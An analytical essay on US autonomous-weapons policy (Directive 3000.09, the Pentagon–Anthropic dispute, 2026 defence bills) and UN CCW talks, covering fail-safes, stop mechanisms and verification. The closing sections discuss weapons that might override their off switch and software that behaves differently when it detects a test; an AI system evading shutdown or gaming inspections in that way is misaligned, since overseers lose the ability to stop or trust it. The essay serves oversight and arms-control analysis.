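The directive also requires tests to confirm that the military can quickly reprogram a weapon's AI to correct unintended behaviour. But a faulty update could reach every drone just as quickly, as one from CrowdStrike reached millions of computers, and the directive does not require the military to release updates in stages.

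### When the link is lost

The 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to be designed so that they could not select new targets if they lost contact. They could still attack targets that an authorised operator had already selected. The 2023 version has no equivalent sentence and mentions degraded communications only as a possible cause of failure.

The change matters less than it appears. Under the 2023 text, a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from the most senior review only if it has no mode in which it is intended to operate as an autonomous weapon. A drone designed to start hunting for targets on its own when jammed would have such a mode, so senior officials would have to approve it. They could also have approved it under the 2012 text, as an exception.

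But the old rule covered accidental behavior as well as intended behavior, and engineers could check it by switching off the radio and seeing what the drone did. The new wording depends on what the weapon is intended to do, so a drone that began selecting targets because of a programming error would still count as semi-autonomous. The general duty to test should catch that error, but a specific rule is easier to check, and a revised directive could restore it in one sentence.

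Neither version requires a drone to hold fire on a target the operator selected before the link failed. If a friendly patrol arrives after the link fails, the drone may still attack. The time limit is the main protection, provided it is short enough.

### Senior review and its exemptions

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and again before the military puts it into use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

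At the first review, the officials check that the design keeps attacks within the commander's limits and accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. They also check that there is a testing plan and a preliminary legal review. At the second, they check the test results, the operators' training and the final legal review. A modified weapon has to go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected opposition are substantially different. The directive doesn't specify whether a network retrained every month counts as substantially different from the previous month's version.

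The design also has to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), this means a person has to assess the circumstances and decide to use the weapon, but a human doesn't have to be in the loop when it selects its targets. A Pentagon official claimed in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the 2023 text doesn't require this.

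Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. So are supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment and not people. The 2023 version extended this exemption to weapons that defend drones.

Patriot and Aegis would probably qualify for the exemption from senior review, since they defend bases and ships under an operator's supervision. The exemption is defensible because missile defence is urgent, and exempt weapons still need testing and ordinary approval. But it means the senior review concentrates on new kinds of weapon, even though the worst documented mistakes in air defence involved familiar ones.

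It can also be hard to tell which category a weapon belongs in. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of policy. Its example is Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. If only a software setting separates the two modes, a programming error or a hacker could change it, even though the directive forbids commanders to do so without approval.

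In another of Just Security's examples, a brigade sends drones to attack a formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The directive lets an operator of semi-autonomous weapons select a "specific target group", but it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one. Such a group cannot be as broad as "any armored vehicle". Just Security considers this unsettled, but the 2023 text excludes general classes and even a particular model of tank. By this definition, a Molniya sent to find propane tanks would be an autonomous weapon.

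Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) thought the new version imposed no major new limits but turned a vague review into a usable procedure, with a flowchart and a working group. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the risks. Both assessments seem right, because the directive sets out what officials should examine before they approve a weapon but does not prohibit any kind of autonomous weapon outright.

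### Waivers, and who hears about them

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. Under the 2012 version, the waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 version dropped that exception, although a separate clause still requires the armed services to check that each weapon is lawful.

The public record doesn't show how many weapons have gone through the review or received a waiver. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Just Security found no reports that the United States had authorised an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but also no direct statement from the Pentagon that it hadn't.

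The Pentagon has to tell Congress's defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, and to report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A newer law, listed in AGORA's database of AI laws as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, requires notice of each waiver within 30 days, with the reason for it and how long it should last. The law allows a classified annex. Congress may learn of a waiver only after the decision, so the notices help it object to waivers more than prevent them.

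### Anthropic's refusal

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its rules for the Pentagon, but it refused to allow its AI to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, but he objected that today's most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them.

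Trump responded on February 27 by telling federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it. Anthropic went to court on March 9, and a district court granted it a preliminary injunction on March 26. On April 8 an appeals court denied the company's request for a stay. The Congressional Research Service describes that denial as undoing the injunction.

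The Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon, so the dispute was about what the Pentagon might do later. The Pentagon had a fair point that an elected government should decide how to defend the country, rather than a supplier. But "lawful" is a low standard for an unreliable weapon. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, for example, followed its rules of engagement. A supplier's refusal is also a weak safeguard, since the Pentagon can turn to another company.

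### Ninety days to rewrite the directive

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, and told it to review the directive every year after that. The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also argues that competitors are using military AI with little regard for human oversight. LaBossiere expected such competition to make armed robots hard to resist.

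The memorandum still requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It also gives officials 120 days to produce standard methods for testing AI. The new directive's protection against loss of control would depend on which barriers the Pentagon considers unnecessary.

One clause, which seems to respond to the dispute with Anthropic, requires the government to make sure that no company or enemy can disable an AI system that American forces depend on. This has a good security reason, because a hacker could use a supplier's off-switch, or a company could cut off a service, as happened to Russia's drone operators in February 2026. But the supplier may be the first to discover a dangerous flaw, and under this rule it would have to persuade the government to act.

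On June 12, a week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth warning that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that enemies might cause such incidents on purpose by manipulating "hastily fielded systems" (Gallego, 2026). American forces depend on allies for bases and permission to fly over their territory. A host government might withdraw that permission if an American drone killed people in its country.

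No enemy is publicly known to have done this, but Gallego's scenario is more plausible than one in which hackers take command of a whole fleet. False position signals or a misleading pattern on a vehicle might be enough to make a drone attack the wrong target, even if the enemy couldn't choose which one, and a single such attack could have the political effect the enemy wanted. Gallego's assumption that slow reviews would prevent it is weaker. The Patriot system was nearly 20 years old when it shot down the Tornado without any enemy deception.

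Gallego asked Hegseth six questions, including whether the Pentagon had assessed this threat and how often it briefs allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. He requested answers by June 26. The week after Gallego wrote to Hegseth, NOTUS reported that he had not yet received a reply.

### Fail-safes and a smaller test office

Two days before Gallego's letter, the Senate Armed Services Committee had finished its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft would put the directive's review process into law, so the Pentagon could not remove it by rewriting its own policy. According to Liang, autonomous weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or stop an attack, and have fail-safes for manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets.

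Read literally, those rules would exclude a drone like the Molniya, which has no receiver for a stop order. A court or an official would have to decide whether stopping a drone before launch counts as a way to intervene. Yet the draft largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The draft would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This may be its most useful idea, since both the Lohatlha accident and the Patriot shootdowns had precedents that could have served as warnings. With a shared record, every unit that has the same weapon could learn from one unit's near miss, provided that people report their mistakes and others read the reports.

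Much of the checking would fall to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon office that oversees realistic testing. Under the 2023 directive, the office approves test plans for major weapons, judges whether the tests were good enough and directs retesting after changes. The Senate draft would add to its duties, but the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds in its 2027 budget request.

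The armed services carry out most of the tests themselves, so this wouldn't necessarily mean a third as many test flights. The greater risk is that fewer people would be available to notice if all the flights took place over one desert in clear weather. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that the budget request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which buys and integrates drones, rose to about $54 billion, 240 times its initial budget of $225 million. Meanwhile, the office that checks the testing has a third as much money as before.

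The House version of the defence bill was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that it would have extended the directive to mission planning. This would have helped close a gap, because an AI model at headquarters that assigns targets to drones may not count as a weapon under the current directive.

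### The case for moving faster

Matt Mande and Kateryna Bondar, who called the Zaporizhzhia strike the first documented case of its kind, make a good case for speed in their CSIS paper. They argue that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is already using autonomous drones and learning from every attack. Crewed aircraft also put people at risk. When Iran shot down an American F-15E on April 2, 2026, the effort to rescue its two-person crew involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of people.

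Slow approval can itself be dangerous, because weapons in the field keep a known flaw while engineers test the patch. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology could be out of date in six months, which is a good argument for the annual reviews the memorandum requires.

Bondar and Mande probably overestimate how much Russia learns, though, because drones without a radio link send back no video. Russia also has little reason to count the civilians its drones kill by mistake, whereas an army that wants to reduce such deaths has to count them first.

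Their proposal is more careful than the slogan. They want American forces to experiment during their own exercises, with systematic analysis after each mission of how the AI behaved and where it failed. This would produce more test data and is compatible with the 2023 directive, but it would need a well-funded office to collect and judge the results.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the rewrite because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He also thinks Congress should put the central role of human judgment into law. He is right that the military wants reliable weapons, since no commander wants a drone that attacks its own side. But the Army wanted Patriot to be reliable too, and it still ignored Hawley's warning about automatic mode for 11 years.

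A better revision would speed up approval of recognition software updates for drones that have a separate monitor and stop circuit, and keep the full review for changes to those safeguards. The 2023 text partly allows this already, since it calls for retesting that is "appropriate and tailored" to the change.

### The position in December 2026

The Pentagon's deadline passed on September 3. There seems to be no public record of a revised directive, so the 2023 text presumably remains in force. The Pentagon could have finished a revision without publishing it, but the law would then require it to notify the defence committees within 30 days.

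The House passed its version of the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). The House Armed Services Committee released a final version on December 8 (Smith, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a section on standards for autonomous defences against small drones. It is not yet confirmed whether the final version keeps the Senate committee's fail-safes and incident repository. The test office's budget was also unsettled in mid-November, when the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still drafting the separate bill that provides the money.

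The Pentagon has meanwhile set new deadlines for using the weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on plans for a command that would unite the Pentagon's drone efforts and begin operating by October 1, 2027. If the Pentagon had updated the directive on time, the directive's first annual review would have been due a month before that date.

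## International rules for weapons that escape control

The Eighth Hague Convention of 1907 set rules for naval weapons that nobody controls any longer. A mine anchored to the seabed must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, whether a storm, a rusty chain or an enemy minesweeper set it adrift. A mine laid without an anchor must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it "ceases to control" it. A torpedo must become harmless once it has missed.

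An anchored mine can meet this rule with a simple switch. The pull of the mooring cable holds the switch closed, and if the cable breaks, a spring opens it and disconnects the detonator. Because the break itself makes the mine safe, the mine doesn't need to receive an order or recognise a ship. But these mechanisms corrode, and navies may not fit or maintain them. In March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, drifting mines turned up off Turkey and Romania, and Russia and Ukraine blamed each other. Navy divers had to dispose of the mines because nobody could assume they were harmless.

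### Landmines with a time limit

The 1996 Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) applies a similar idea, with numerical limits, to anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. At least 90% of these mines must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that disables it, such as a battery that runs down, and no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

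If the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup may fail in only 1% of the mines that didn't destroy themselves:

0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

A fairly unreliable mechanism can therefore meet a strict limit when combined with a better backup. The battery is a good backup because a mine with an electric fuse can't fire without current, whatever else has gone wrong.

Anyone who has the mines can check these figures. If 30 mines on a test range all destroy themselves within 30 days, the true failure rate is probably below 10%, by the 3/n rule. Checking the limit of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 mines and four months.

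There is less evidence from the field. GAO reported in 2002 that American forces had scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War, and that a contractor clearing one sector of Kuwait had found well over a thousand still intact. The protocol didn't exist in 1991, but its first limit, applied to all these mines, would have allowed 11,800 to remain after 30 days. The mines may well have met that limit, although the contractor searched only part of the battlefield. They still did much worse than the Pentagon's tests had suggested. The count also doesn't show how many could still explode, because a mine with a dead battery looks the same as a live one.

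The protocol is less strict about scattered anti-vehicle mines. These need a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism only "to the extent feasible", with a backup that disables the mine once it no longer serves its military purpose. The protocol sets no limit on how often these mechanisms may fail.

### The UN's rolling text

In 2023 the CCW's member states asked a group of governmental experts to draft elements of an "instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be a treaty. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a draft that diplomats called the rolling text. The version of December 18, 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has detailed wording on weapons that might escape control:

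| Subject | What the December 2025 text requires or recommends |
|---|---|
| Predictability | Nobody may use a weapon whose effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require |
| Limits | States should restrict the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks |
| Human intervention | The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without a human, including by learning during the mission |
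| Stopping | People should be able to deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner", "and/or" it should be able to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself |

None of these limits is numerical. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defended them as a minimum in September 2026. But its delegate acknowledged that they set no maximum area or time, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

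No single time limit would suit mines, drones and ships. The 1907 allowance of an hour was modest for a mine drifting with the current, but a drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 108 km in that time. The experts could still have set a limit for each type of weapon, as the 1996 protocol did for scattered mines. Without one, testers lack the fixed standard they have for mines and can only argue about whether a drone stopped in a "timely" way.

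The limit on the number of attacks would be the most useful against a flaw shared by a whole fleet. If 1,000 drones carry two missiles each, a shared targeting error could cause up to 2,000 wrong attacks. Norway's delegate suggested that a weapon might need new permission after a set number of attacks. If each drone needed permission after its first attack, the same error could cause at most 1,000 wrong attacks before people had a chance to intervene. The chair's September draft removed the reference to the number of attacks. Denmark welcomed the change, while Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted the reference restored.

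The December text would also have restricted these weapons to "military objects", but that restriction was gone by July 2026. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a stricter version that would allow only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Other objects can return to civilian use before a weapon reaches them. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning, for example, may be an ordinary bus again by the time a drone finds it. The ICRC's rule would also have ruled out the filling station in Zaporizhzhia as a target, even if Russia had claimed that soldiers were using it. However, it would not prevent a weapon from misidentifying a target.

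### What the experts adopted

The group adopted its report by consensus on September 4, 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others had weakened it. The final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, or the design and development of weapons. A month earlier, the ICRC had called the requirements for predictability and reliability essential to meaningful human control.

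The day before the adoption, the chair had also removed a paragraph that, according to Austria's delegate, dealt with manufacturing, because some states thought it sounded like a treaty (United Nations transcript, September 3). Under the corresponding paragraph in the December version, states were not to make or stockpile weapons that they couldn't use lawfully. The adopted report therefore seems to discourage states less from building an unpredictable weapon than from using one. This is a serious loss, because engineers have to build in a separate stop circuit before the weapon reaches a commander.

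The report does keep a requirement that people can understand how the weapons will be used and what effects to expect, as the chair explained when presenting it. Its definition also has an advantage over the American directive's. The directive's senior review depends largely on how a weapon is intended to operate, but the chair told delegates that the UN definition depends on what a weapon can do, according to a United Nations transcript. A drone that could hunt for targets by itself would therefore count as autonomous even if a software setting normally stopped it from doing so.

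### Will the weapon obey?

A rule that people must be able to deactivate a weapon is of little use if the weapon doesn't follow the order. Colijn and Podar raised this "stop button problem" in 2025. The December text doesn't mention it or require the stop mechanism to be separate from the software it is supposed to stop.

Defenders of the text can reasonably answer that an army hasn't followed the recommendation that people be able to deactivate the weapon if the weapon can override its off switch. The text would also prohibit using any weapon whose effects can't be limited. It offers self-deactivation as an alternative, which doesn't depend on the weapon responding to a command. A timer that cuts the power to a drone's missiles after an hour would work even on a drone without a radio, like the Molniya.

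But a timer inside the weapon's main software could fail when that software fails. And because the rules say "and/or", a drone with a ten-hour timer and no way to receive a stop order might comply with them. The experts could fix much of this by requiring that the main software be unable to disable the mechanism that stops the weapon. That requirement would cover all three of LaBossiere's routes, and diplomats could adopt it without agreeing on whether machines will ever resist their owners.

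In September, states argued mostly about how much intervention was practical. Ireland wanted people to be able to act on their judgments throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore's delegate objected that air defences may have only seconds to respond. Finland's delegate added that every weapon has a "point of no return", after which nobody can abort the attack. Both points are true of some weapons, but a drone that patrols for hours before firing usually leaves plenty of time to stop it. Norway's delegate replied that the proposal called only for people to be able to act on a judgment whenever the law required one, not for constant control.

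Pakistan's delegate pointed out a weakness in the alternatives, which distinguished less clearly between care and capacity. A commander who was careful before launch could satisfy a duty of care even if the weapon then did something nobody could stop.

The United States objected to "in a timely manner" because the laws of war set no general time limit on weapons. It proposed that states should, "to the extent feasible", neutralise or deactivate a weapon when it no longer serves its military purpose. It took this wording from the 1996 protocol's article on anti-vehicle mines, and so followed the protocol's loose standard rather than its strict numerical one.

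Whether a weapon serves a military purpose is also a poor test of whether it has escaped control. A drone that attacks both enemy tanks and friendly lorries still serves a military purpose, but its owner needs to stop it. The American delegation proposed another clause, on redirecting, suspending or cancelling attacks where feasible, that would cover this case. It also wanted firmer wording on limiting harm to civilians, arguing that commanders' ability to limit a weapon's effects wasn't enough.

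China preferred to include deactivation and self-destruction "as needed" and wanted to drop the references to duration and area. Israel saw the whole list of measures as practical tools that states could use where appropriate. If states can choose freely from the list, an army under pressure will probably leave out the measures that make its drones easiest to defeat.

### The decision of November 21, 2026

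Support for negotiations had been growing. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that 42 countries said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members. Those 70 are a majority, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

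Before the November review conference in Geneva, seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that after a week of talks, states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing themselves to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but acknowledged that people might focus on what it lacked.

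Russia had resisted the most. At a preparatory meeting in September, its delegate saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Citing Politico and NPR, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week in November, so delegates met informally to get around its veto. It also reports that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules.

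France suggested a compromise with binding and non-binding parts. Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. The experts have until 2028 to report back, and their rules could still be binding or optional.

States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this in 1997, after the CCW had produced only the limits in Amended Protocol II. Most countries joined the mine ban treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have the same weakness, since the states building the most capable weapons could stay out and their neighbours might feel unsafe being bound by it.

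A rule's content may matter more than whether it is legally binding. A binding duty to stop a weapon in a "timely" way would leave armies a lot of room to decide what "timely" means. A voluntary standard might instead allow no more than one drone in 1,000 to keep its missiles armed an hour after losing contact. It would then at least be possible to tell which armies met the standard.

### Checking another country's software

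Even a precise rule is hard to enforce if nobody can check compliance. The December text relies on each state to review its own weapons and encourages states to share good practice voluntarily. Turkey accepted the final report on the understanding that it didn't require anyone to share source code or training data. Other states are unlikely to share these either, since an enemy who could read a drone's code could look for ways to hijack it.

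Access to the code wouldn't be enough to tell inspectors what a weapon runs, because a state could show them one program and install another. Inspectors could take a digital fingerprint of the approved program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software, and compare it with the fingerprint of the program on a stored drone. They would have to read the drone's memory directly, because altered software could report the expected fingerprint. A match would prove only that the two programs were the same, so inspectors would also have to check the approved program itself first. The state could still replace the program with an update the day after they left.

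Inspectors could instead test what the drones do. Suppose a state has secretly removed the required limits from 10% of its drones, and inspectors choose 30 at random, cut each one's radio link and see whether it holds fire. The chance that they find at least one violation is:

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

If the state has altered only 1% of its drones, the chance falls to 26%. Software can also behave differently when it detects a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and cut their pollution only during them. A drone could detect a test range much more easily, from its position alone.

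Physical limits are easier to check. Inspectors can measure a battery, or confirm that a timer in a missile's power supply has no connection to the main computer, without seeing the weapon's most secret software, such as the code that recognises a tank. This is another advantage of a separate stop mechanism. Inspectors can also seal the circuit and look for signs of tampering on the next visit, though a state could still remove the timer when war began. The 1996 protocol has no inspectors even for mines and relies mainly on national reports and consultation.

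Verification matters less for some safeguards than for others. An army wants its drones to obey a recall and not attack its own soldiers, so it will probably try to keep those safeguards whatever its enemies do. It has less reason to keep a safeguard that protects the other side's civilians, or one that lets an enemy stop its attack by jamming. If each side suspects the other of removing such a safeguard, both may remove it.

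After a war starts, most of the evidence is likely to come from wreckage, as it did in Zaporizhzhia. An army that wants to hide a violation can encrypt its software. Requiring drones to destroy themselves could make wreckage even harder to check, because the self-destruction could also destroy the computer investigators need to examine.
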